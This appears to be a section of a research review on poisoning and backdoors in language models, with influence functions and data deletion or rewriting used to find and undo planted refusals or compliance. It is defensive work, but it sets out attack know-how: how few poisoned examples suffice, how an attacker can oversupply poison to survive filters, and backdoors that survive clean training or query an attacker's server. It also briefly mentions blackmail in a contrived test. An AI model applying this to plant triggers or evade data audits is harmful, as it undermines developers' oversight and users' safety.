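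Other behaviours can last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) taught models to run an attacker's command, and the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a rare trigger, one 4-billion-parameter model gave the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly's 250, the figure was 1.4%. The number of documents needed to plant a behaviour may therefore be far too small for it to survive clean training. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that clean training can even strengthen a planted behaviour that earns reward. Their model learned to consult an attacker's server for correct answers.

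Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their attacks against a full modern training process. The best current reading is that a few dozen poisoned examples can switch refusals off in a model that gets no further training. That condition fits most customers' fine-tuning jobs better than a large developer's.

### Assembling data from many contributors

Suppose 500 people each write 200 examples for a dataset of 100,000. If an attack needed 1% of the data, five contributors would have to submit nothing but poisoned examples. If it needs 50 examples, one contributor can supply them by poisoning a quarter of their work. If the project grows to 5,000 contributors and a million examples, an attack that needed 1% of the data would take 50 people. An attack that needs 50 examples still takes a quarter of one person's work, there are ten times as many people who might do it, and the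 attacker doesn't have to know how large the dataset will be.

Spot checks lose their power in a similar way. If reviewers read a random fraction f of the data and there are k poisoned examples, the chance that they come across at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a dataset contains 50 poisoned examples, a team that reads a random 5% of it has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. That means reading 50 examples in a set of 1,000 but 5,000 in a set of 100,000. A team that always reads 500 would almost certainly see a poisoned example in the smaller set, but would have only a 22% chance in the larger one. The team would also have to recognise the example as poisoned, which is easy when the answer is harmful but hard when it is just "Sure".

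Filters also have to remove more of the poison if an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. An attacker who needs 50 examples can submit 500, and 50 will remain after a filter removes 90% of them. The same filter would stop an attack that needed a certain share of the data and barely reached it.

Some precautions still help. A project can limit how many examples each person contributes, though the limit would have to be a few dozen to matter for refusals, and an attacker can open several accounts. Reviewers can concentrate on the small part of the data in which someone makes a harmful request, instead of sampling everything. The easiest protection is probably to train on the public's contributions first and finish with safety data from trusted writers, since later clean training removed most of these triggers in the experiments. To identify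 the poisoned examples or the person who sent them, the developer would still need a way to trace the behaviour back to the data.

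## Finding planted examples with influence functions

A developer who finds that a certain phrase makes a model stop refusing will want to know which training examples taught it to. Finding these examples is called training data attribution, and the best-known tool for it is the influence function, a score from statistics. In tests on language models, influence functions have often found planted examples less reliably than much simpler scores.

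### Reweighting one example

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples,

J(θ) = (1/N) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)],

where L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example zᵢ for a model with weights θ. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves by a small amount Δθ. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so at the new one

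∇J(θ* + Δθ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δθ) = 0.

The gradient of J was zero at θ*, and moving by Δθ changes it by about HΔθ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. The second term is about ε∇L(z, θ*). Solving for the movement gives

Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

An auditor cares about some behaviour f(θ), such as the log-probability of a particular harmful reply to a particular prompt. That changes by about ∇f(θ*)ᵀΔθ, and dividing by ε gives the influence score:

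influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

−∇L is the direction in which z pushes the weights. H⁻¹ shrinks that push in directions where the loss on the whole dataset curves steeply, because moving the weights that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. ∇f measures how strongly the behaviour responds to changes in the weights. A positive score means giving z more weight in training would make the reply more likely. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding a second copy of z, and −1/N to deleting it. Some papers use the loss on the reply as f, which reverses the sign.

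A model with one weight shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose the weight is θ and the loss on an example with value z is (θ − z)²/2. The best weight is then the average of the examples. If ten examples average 5, the best weight is 5. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so an eleventh example with value 16 has an influence of 11 on the weight. Dividing by the ten original examples gives a predicted movement of 1.1. The weight actually moves by 1, because the average of all eleven examples is 6.

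### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Developers stop training before that point, and many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, so H may have no inverse.

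Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, dealt with both problems by replacing H with G + λI, where G is a related matrix with no negative curvature, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small "damping" constant that guarantees an inverse. The score then estimates only how the weights would move to fit z slightly better while staying close to the present weights and outputs. That may differ from what would have happened if z had been missing from the start.

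They then approximated G with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. Within a layer, one token's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC assumes that these vary independently, so it can store one small matrix for each vector instead of one huge matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, the full matrix would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 16 million each. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions these small matrices define but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data.

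EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older iterative method and far faster. Grosse and colleagues applied it to some of the layers in models with up to 52 billion parameters. Even with EK-FAC, the auditor needs a gradient for every training example. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report in *IF-GUIDE* that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one high-end processor. A smaller stand-in model and other shortcuts cut that to 7.5 hours.

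### Cheaper scores

The simplest shortcut is to leave out H⁻¹ and multiply the two gradients directly. This gradient similarity has its own justification. One training step on z with learning rate η lowers the loss on another example z′ by about

η ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ∇L(z′, θ),

so examples whose gradients point the same way help each other.

Representation similarity needs no gradients. It compares the model's activations on a training example with its activations on the query, typically at the last token. A probe scores each training example by how far its activations lie along one chosen direction, such as a direction for refusal. Both methods measure whether an example resembles the behaviour, not whether it caused the behaviour.

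### One trigger and several

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches on planted triggers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase and refuse those that didn't, using about 300 training examples for each trigger. For each test prompt with a trigger, they ranked the training examples and counted an example as correct only if it had the same trigger. The table shows the percentage of these test prompts for which the top-ranked example was correct. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways to approximate the curvature term.

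| Score | Llama, 1 trigger | Llama, 3 | Llama, 5 | Mistral, 1 trigger | Mistral, 3 | Mistral, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 72.0 | 32.7 | 42.6 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 20.0 |
| Influence, LiSSA | 72.0 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 20.0 |
| Influence, DataInf | 73.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 | 79.0 | 31.0 | 16.3 |
| Representation similarity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.7 |

The researchers also measured coverage, the share of correct examples among the top-ranked 300 or so. With one trigger, coverage was 73 to 79% for the first three scores and at least 98% for representation similarity. With five triggers, it fell to 18 to 27% for the first three scores and about 90% for representation similarity.

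The results for one trigger are less impressive than they look. The dataset seems to include an equally large group of examples without a trigger, in which case guessing would be right half the time with one trigger and a sixth of the time with five. The drop with several triggers overstates the problem for an auditor, because the test counts a top-ranked example with a different trigger as a mistake, even though it is still a poisoned example that the auditor would want to find.

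In another test, closer to an auditor's task, the researchers mixed 20 harmful examples with about 230 harmless ones. Fine-tuning on this mix made Llama comply with 90% of harmful requests. Given a harmful reply from the tuned Llama, representation similarity ranked a harmful example first 98% of the time, DataInf 7% of the time, and gradient similarity and LiSSA less than 1% of the time. 
Random picking would have chosen a harmful example 8% of the time.

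Li and colleagues call that nearly perfect identification, but it applies only to the first example on the list. The top 20 examples ranked by representation similarity included 51% of the harmful examples for Llama and 16% for Mistral. Deleting those 20 would leave about 10 harmful examples in the Llama dataset and 17 in the Mistral dataset, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with only ten.

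### Why the influence scores did badly

The first of Li and colleagues' three reasons is that damping makes the inverse Hessian so close to a multiple of the identity that the curvature has almost no effect. This would explain why LiSSA and plain gradient similarity gave nearly identical results. Their proof relies on the Hessian having low rank, but their approximation requires its curvature to be small compared with the damping term λ, which is a different condition. Another, simpler explanation is that they ran LiSSA for ten steps, while Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands. Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC.

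The second reason is that gradients become unreliable as training converges, and the influence scores did fluctuate from one saved copy of the model to the next. The third is that changes in weights don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama's weights the same distance (0.13), yet compliance with harmful requests differed by 90 percentage points. But an influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size, so equal distances are weak evidence against using influence scores. The study found that low-compute approximations of influence did badly, but how well a more accurate one would do is still an open question.

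The task was also easy for representation similarity, because each query contained the same trigger phrase as the examples it was meant to find. For some triggers, the replies also began with a stock opening specific to that trigger. A fairer test would include decoys, which are examples that contain the trigger but have a harmless response. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses 500 decoys and 500 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000.

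*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested methods for finding planted examples in a set of 5,000, 5% of which contained a trigger that changed the sentiment of responses. Methods based on weight gradients did poorly, which the paper attributes to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were. A method based on gradients of the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

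*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) included EK-FAC in a benchmark that hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. No method was best on every task, and classifiers that use only the text sometimes did as well or better. The attribution methods became much less accurate when the harmless data also contained refusals of toxic requests, which are very common in real safety data. This is a serious weakness for auditing refusals, because a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request share a prompt and differ only in the response.

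### Changing the query

Features that an example shares with almost any query also raise its raw influence score. Coalson and colleagues found that high-scoring documents often contained common words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity. They therefore subtracted each document's average influence on non-toxic text from its influence on toxic text, and scored individual tokens instead of whole documents.

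*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) also subtracts one score from another, but starts from a single mistake by the model. The paper studies image classifiers, where the attacker adds a hidden pattern to some training images so that the model mislabels any image with that pattern. The method first computes the influence of every training image on one mislabelled test image. It then gives the test image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and computes the influences again. Poisoned training images lose influence under nearly every change because the change breaks the link between the pattern and the wrong label, while the influence of clean images shows no clear trend. The method flags the training images whose scores fall sharply under enough of the changes.

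The experiments tested three attacks on each of two image datasets. Each dataset had 50,000 images, of which 125 to 500 were poisoned. In the table, precision is the share of flagged images that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that were flagged.

| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | EK-FAC: precision | EK-FAC: recall | Δ-Influence: precision | Δ-Influence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
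| Frequency trigger, CIFAR10 | 500 | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR10 | 500 | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| Patch trigger, CIFAR10 | 350 | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR100 | 125 | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR100 | 125 | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| Patch trigger, CIFAR100 | 350 | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |

Δ-Influence matched or improved both figures in every case, but most of the images it flagged were still clean. To catch all 500 poisoned images in the first row, EK-FAC had to flag about 17,000 of the 50,000 images and Δ-Influence about 3,800. On a third dataset, with larger images and more poison, using more mislabelled test images raised the precision of Δ-Influence against a patch trigger from 49% with one image to 67% with ten.

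The same idea might work on text. To find a planted refusal, an auditor could compare how much each example influences the model to refuse a question about one political party with how much it influences the model to refuse the matched question about another. The *Δ-Influence* experiments didn't include language models, so whether poisoned text would show the same drop is still untested.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the query in a different way. Any single reply contains many details that have nothing to do with the behaviour. One of their test replies encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, and ordinary influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence replaces the log-probability of the reply with

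f(θ) = vᵀa(x, θ),

where a(x, θ) is the model's activation on the test input x and v is a direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". The rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the same reply, this pointed to training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Half of each dataset was bad. They judged each ranking by retraining the model without the top-ranked examples, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

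This method is no faster than ordinary influence functions. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161, and neither figure includes preparing the curvature term. Kowal and colleagues show that ignoring the curvature and some other terms reduces the formula to a simple probe. One version measures how far the training response lies along v compared with the model's own response, and took 142 seconds. The other uses only the training response and took 57 seconds. Both worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions. When the data consisted of mathematical mistakes and the tests measured "evil", the faster version sometimes failed completely.

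An auditor looking for planted refusals could use the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues as v. This should help most when the planted refusals vary in wording, since the direction does not depend on any one reply. But genuine safety refusals would probably get high scores too, so the auditor would still have to separate them from the planted ones.

### Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

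Nobody has to plant an example for it to do harm. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which examples in ordinary instruction data do most to weaken refusals. They took ten harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and scored every harmless example z by

score(z) = g(z)ᵀg_harm − g(z)ᵀg_safe,

where g(z) is the example's gradient over the first ten tokens of its response, scaled to a standard length, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients for the harmful answers and the refusals. They also tried representation similarity to the harmful examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 selected examples for five passes and tested it on 520 harmful requests.

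| Training examples | Alpaca: harmful compliance | Dolly: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 with the highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 most similar in representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |

The original model complied with none of the requests. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised compliance to 65.8%, about as much as the selected Alpaca examples did. The subtraction was essential because, without the refusals in the score, the lowest-ranked Dolly examples did far more damage (47.9%) than the highest-ranked ones (4.9%). The examples chosen with Llama-2-7B also weakened other models more than random ones did, raising Llama 3 8B's harmful compliance to 43–57%, compared with 26% for random examples.

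Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions. To check whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the responses in 100 random examples as lists, and harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such examples teach the model to open with something like "1." instead of an apology. This fits Qi, Panda and colleagues' account of how safety training depends on the first few tokens.

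An auditor can compute the scores from the model before fine-tuning, so a company could rank the examples in a customer's file in advance and read or remove the top-ranked ones, even though no content filter would flag them. Gradient scores are the safer choice for this because representation similarity ranked school mathematics problems backwards. Harmful compliance was 18.3% after training on the top 100 and 47.3% after training on the bottom 100.

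Later tests have been mixed. Guo and colleagues found that even the Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety weakened refusals, so low-ranked examples are not always safe. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) selected 100 damaging examples another way, by looking for outliers with a score based on how strongly each example influences the model's loss on that same example. Fine-tuning on these examples weakened the safety of many models, and the selection method needs no harmful examples for comparison.

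The largest test is by Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*. They dropped the curvature term, used only the last four blocks of layers and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, which let them process 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight processors. To test the scores, they took models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code and compared the training examples with the models' harmful replies. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time in Mistral but only 60.4% in Qwen (chance is 50%). They also report that removing high-scoring examples from the large dataset protected models better than He and colleagues' method did.

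### How many flags are right

Even a detector far better than most of these produces mostly false alarms when poisoned examples are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It flags 19 poisoned examples and about 100 clean ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

| Size of dataset | Poisoned examples | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
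|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 119 | 19 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1,019 | 19 | 2% |

As the dataset grows, the attacker's 20 examples stay almost as effective, according to Souly and colleagues, while the auditor's list gets longer. Tests in which half the data is bad, like those of Kowal and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform against a small attack.

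A list can still be useful when only 16% of its examples are poisoned. If the poison is recognisable on sight, one person can check 119 examples in an afternoon, but not 10,000. Deleting all 119 unread would remove only 1% of the clean data and leave one poisoned example, which is too few for most attacks.

The 95% and 1% are generous assumptions. In the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, if the scores of secure and insecure code followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the secure examples would catch about 22% of the insecure ones with Mistral and about 3% with Qwen.

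### What the auditor must already know

An influence score measures a training example's effect on a particular behaviour, so the auditor has to choose the behaviour before computing anything. This is easy after an incident. If a patient complains that a medical chatbot refused to answer a question, the auditor can use that question as the query. Li, Li and colleagues call this kind of work poisoning forensics. Before an incident, the auditor would have to guess, for example, that someone has taught the model to refuse questions about one party's healthcare policy, and could then check the guess by asking the model such a question.

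If the attacker used a trigger phrase, the auditor may not know it but can guess that the attacker would want harmful compliance. The auditor can then compute each training example's influence on a harmful reply, even if the model would never give that reply without the trigger. This might find poisoned examples with openly harmful answers, though an ordinary content filter would probably find those too. It is less likely to find examples whose response is just "Sure".

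Some methods need no query, including the outlier score of Guan and colleagues and the high-loss filter that missed planted refusals. *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly each example's gradient is spread over its singular values. In its tests, poisoned examples had a more even spread than clean ones across several kinds of attack and proportions of poison. Planted refusals could be an exception because they are short and repetitive, which might produce unusually simple gradients.

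All of these methods also require the training data, and most require the model's weights, so a company that fine-tunes models for customers can use them but someone who downloads a finished model can't.

### The smallest attacks

Nobody appears to have tested influence scores on attacks as small as the most striking ones. The closest experiments used 20 harmful examples among about 230 (Li, Zhao and colleagues) and fewer than 100 among 10,000 (*DATE-LM*). A direct test would be to hide 20 to 50 trigger examples in a set of 100,000, as Souly and colleagues did, or 20 refusals on a narrow subject in a set of 10,000, as Al Mamun and colleagues did, and report how many appear near the top when the set is ranked by influence score. Both groups already have models whose behaviour is known to come from those examples, so only the scoring remains to be done.

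In some small attacks, there are no harmful examples hidden among benign ones for influence functions to find. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed a model's refusals with ten harmful examples, those ten were the entire dataset. Ranking them by influence would not tell an auditor whether the dataset as a whole is harmful, but comparing the model's refusals before and after training would. In the attack by Russinovich and colleagues, the dataset was a single prompt and the model wrote its own responses. The harmful instruction was in the judge's scoring rules, so a search of the training examples would not find it.

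## Whether changing the flagged examples changes abstention

After ranking the training examples, an auditor can delete the top-ranked ones and retrain the model. Two studies from 2026 tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In July, Rosser and Lee reported that deletion reduced a model's refusals but hardly changed its other behaviors. In September, Luo and colleagues reported that deletion had weak and erratic effects on both abstention and refusal, whereas rewriting the responses in the same examples changed both.

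### Deleting a tenth or a quarter of the data

Rosser and Lee used OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers also publish its training data and intermediate copies. They took the copy saved just before supervised fine-tuning and trained a LoRA adapter on 25,000 examples, about 1% of OLMo's own fine-tuning data. They then picked seven behaviours that seemed to appear with this training, including using bold text, arguing both sides of a question, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

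For each behaviour, they scored all 25,000 examples with EK-FAC, a probe, comparisons of activations before and after training, and a language-model judge. They deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained from the same starting point and tested the new model on 100 questions. As a control, they deleted the same number of examples at random.

Deleting the flagged examples hardly changed most behaviours. For instance, deleting the 2,500 top-ranked examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only 50 examples, or about 0.2%, pair "valid" with a word such as "feelings". The exception was refusal, which fell more when the flagged examples were deleted than when random ones were. It fell most when the deleted examples were selected using the probe or the judge.

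Two further experiments support this. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviours but no increase in refusal. Adding the top quarter of the examples flagged for refusal to the coding problems brought refusal back. The flagged quarter therefore contained enough to teach the model refusal, although at 6,250 examples it is far larger than the smallest sets that have done so elsewhere.

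Their explanation is that the starting model already had most of these habits, and fine-tuning only made it act like an assistant more consistently. When they made the starting model begin its reasoning with "Okay", several behaviours became more common, but refusal did not. Refusal had to come from the fine-tuning data, so deleting data could remove it. However, validating feelings also seemed to come from fine-tuning, and deleting data mostly did not remove it.

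The tuned model also gave a usable assistant's answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. One deletion seemed to remove a behaviour, but only because the resulting model never learned to act as an assistant.

Readers particularly questioned the researchers' finding that the model used bold just as often after they removed the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data. One reader ran a quick replication with Claude and found that removing the asterisks did reduce bold when it covered the right examples, not only the coding data. It also found bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with the researchers' 29%, which would leave much less for fine-tuning to add. The reader said different test questions might explain the gap and asked for the code.

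Another reader pointed out that OLMo's earlier training already includes much of the same kind of material as its fine-tuning data. The authors agreed, and said this was why they had repeated some experiments starting from an even earlier copy of the model. Deletion worked somewhat better there for the two behaviours they tried. They also accepted that their work doesn't apply to filtering the text used in the first stage of training. Nobody in these exchanges challenged the result for refusal or reported replicating it.

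### A test with known bad data

Deletion might have failed because the scores flagged the wrong examples. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete.

| Method of choosing | Bad examples caught | Misaligned answers after retraining |
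|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | – | 18.7% |
| Chance | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge's task was easy because anyone can recognise reckless financial advice by reading it. It still missed 163 bad examples, 2.7% of the remaining data, but the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. Some trigger attacks succeed with fewer than 163 examples, so a judge this accurate would not necessarily stop them.

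EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation comparison did, but the model retrained on its selection gave twice as many misaligned answers. The share of bad examples a ranking finds is therefore an imperfect predictor of how deleting the flagged examples will change the model. Half the data in this test was bad, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that use only a few bad examples.

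### Rewriting the responses

To study epistemic abstention, Luo and colleagues trained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. They then used EK-FAC to rank every example by its influence on abstaining replies to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

In one highly ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because she is fictional. In an example near the bottom, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar or whether the assistant doesn't know, and the assistant compares them anyway.

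The researchers took 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from either end of the ranking. In separate runs they deleted these examples, doubled their weight in the loss, or kept the questions and replaced the responses. They drew the replacements from a pool of 80 generic statements that the model can't answer or, for the opposite effect, 20 generic promises to comply. They trained every model for one pass through the data in a fixed order. When responses were replaced, a typical batch of 128 examples contained about three rewritten ones.

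Retraining after changing the flagged examples had unstable effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Based on the influence scores, deleting the top examples should have weakened abstention and deleting the bottom ones should have strengthened it. No consistent pattern emerged from changing the weight or from changing either 800 or 3,200 examples.

Rewriting the flagged examples changed abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and rewriting more of them generally changed it more. The table shows abstention recall and then precision, as percentages, when the rewritten responses abstained.

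| Model | No change | 1,600 random examples rewritten | Top 1,600 rewritten | Bottom 1,600 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 / 66.3 | 38.5 / 66.3 | 43.0 / 63.1 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 / 74.6 | 47.6 / 67.2 | 56.1 / 69.4 | 63.2 / 63.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 / 72.5 | 47.5 / 72.3 | 62.8 / 66.0 | 49.3 / 71.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 / 77.0 | 50.2 / 72.7 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 63.3 / 67.7 |

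Rewriting the 1,600 lowest-ranked examples raised OLMo2-1B's recall by nearly 14 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a control of 1,600 random examples, so the ranking had identified examples with a larger-than-average effect on recall. Other ways of choosing examples, including gradient similarity and high loss, mostly did little better than random selection on this model.

But the models abstained more without getting much better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. For every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, OLMo2-1B gained about 14 correct abstentions and, judging from the published averages, roughly 12 needless ones. Overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of error, changed by less than 1.5 points in each of the four models. Someone who minds invented answers more than needless abstentions would still prefer the rewritten data.

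The gains were largest on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds used to rank the examples. On questions with missing context, rewriting random examples often worked as well as rewriting the flagged ones, or better. Li and Gu's payphone question lacks context, so an auditor who wanted to change how a model handles it would need a ranking based on similar questions.

Training on that one question raised abstention far more in Li and Gu's experiment than rewriting 1,600 examples did here. But that question was their entire training set, while the rewritten examples were mixed with 62,400 others.

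### Why rewriting does more than deleting

The influence formula helps to explain the difference. Let I(x, y) be the influence on abstention of training on question x with response y, and let N be the size of the dataset. For small changes, the predicted effects of acting on a set of examples are

deleting: −(1/N) × sum of I(x, old response)

rewriting: (1/N) × sum of [I(x, new response) − I(x, old response)].

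Deleting an example can only remove the effect of its old response, while rewriting it also adds the effect of a new response, which can be much larger. Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with new, abstaining responses while holding the original model fixed. The scores rose in every group, and those of the bottom examples went from negative to positive. Rewriting the bottom examples should therefore have the largest effect, as it did in every model except Gemma.

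The formula only covers small changes. Deletion may also fail because the remaining examples are enough to teach the behaviour, so a defender has to delete more when the behaviour needs fewer examples. Suppose 4,000 examples teach a model to refuse but 500 would have been enough. If the defender deletes 3,000, the model still refuses because 1,000 remain. If the defender instead rewrites those 3,000 as helpful answers, the 1,000 refusals have to compete with them.

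The clearest demonstration comes from behaviours other than abstention. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) describes fine-tuning the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. The model learned to express doubt that the year was really 2026 when the responses were written by a newer Gemini model, but not when they were OLMo's originals.

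The researchers then switched to OLMo's responses on only the 734 prompts where either set of responses mentioned a date, and the doubts disappeared. Dropping those prompts instead had almost no effect. They found the same contrast for blackmail in a contrived test, using 540 role-play prompts.

Google DeepMind suggests that removing examples is a poor way to test whether they cause a behaviour when any large enough part of the data can teach it, because the model can still learn the behaviour from the remaining examples. Swapping the responses at least gives the model a different answer to learn.

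### Changing safety refusal

Luo and colleagues repeated their experiment on safety refusal with OLMo2-7B. They ranked the examples by their influence on refusals of 300 harmful requests. The first five result columns below show scores on harmful or jailbreak prompts, where higher means safer. XSTest measures over-refusal on harmless prompts, and a lower score means more over-refusal. All figures are percentages.

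| Change | Examples chosen | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | TrustLLM | WildGuard | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2 | 69.3 | 76.3 | 93.7 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Top | 88.0 | 75.0 | 80.3 | 95.2 | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Bottom | 83.1 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 94.7 | 83.8 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 79.5 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 50.4 |
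| Rewritten to comply | Top | 33.4 | 56.7 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten to comply | Bottom | 47.1 | 54.7 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.4 | 42.0 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 34.6 | 52.0 | 57.3 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 44.4 |
| Deleted | Top | 78.4 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 94.7 | 82.5 | 47.2 |
| Deleted | Bottom | 78.4 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 93.2 | 82.5 | 51.6 |
| Deleted | Random | 76.3 | 64.3 | 72.8 | 92.1 | 80.6 | 60.0 |

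Rewriting the top examples as refusals raised the average of the five safety scores from 80.5% to 84.9%, but it also halved the XSTest score. Rewriting random examples as refusals changed almost nothing.

When the new responses promised to comply, the ranking mattered less. Random and bottom-ranked examples both lowered the average safety score to 54.9%, while top-ranked examples lowered it to 45.5%. On Do Anything Now, a set of jailbreak prompts, random examples lowered the score more than the top or bottom examples did. On WildJailbreak, they lowered it nearly as much as the top examples.

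Deleting the flagged examples barely lowered the average, and deleting random examples lowered it slightly more. Doubling the weight of the examples was no more effective.

The over-refusal scores should be read with some caution. Training on promises to comply should reduce over-refusal, but training on the top examples with these promises also halved the XSTest score. Scores on harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose with refusal training and fell with compliance training, which is also the reverse of what one would expect. The replacement responses may be partly responsible, because they only promise to comply and contain no answer, so a model that copies them neither refuses nor helps. For the same reason, the drop in safety scores may overstate how much harmful help the model gave.

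### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree on the narrow point that both tested, the effect of deleting examples chosen by EK-FAC. In the mixture with risky financial advice, deleting those examples did little better than deleting examples at random. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC for all their deletions, while the successful deletions by Rosser and Lee relied mainly on a probe and a language-model judge.

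The best way to choose examples may depend on whether one plans to rewrite or delete them. When Luo and colleagues used a probe for unanswerable questions to choose examples, rewriting the responses as abstentions had little extra effect, probably because many of them already abstained. But deleting examples to reduce abstention requires finding those that already abstain. The published comparison of selection methods covers only rewriting, so it does not show whether deleting the probe's choices would have weakened abstention.

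The studies also removed different fractions of their data. Either Gemini or OLMo refused only 210 of the 10,000 OLMo prompts that Google DeepMind used. If that rate holds for the data Rosser and Lee used, their 25,000 examples contained at most about 525 refusals. Deleting 2,500 examples, almost five times that number, could remove every refusal, and even a mediocre ranking might catch most of them. Luo and colleagues deleted 1,600 examples from a larger set with plenty of curated safety data, which may have left enough refusals to teach the behaviour.

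Rosser and Lee began with a model that showed little sign of refusing, so almost all of its refusals came from the data they were filtering. The other study used four models from three families. Some of these may have picked up abstention or refusal in earlier training, and the fine-tuning data can't account for that behavior.

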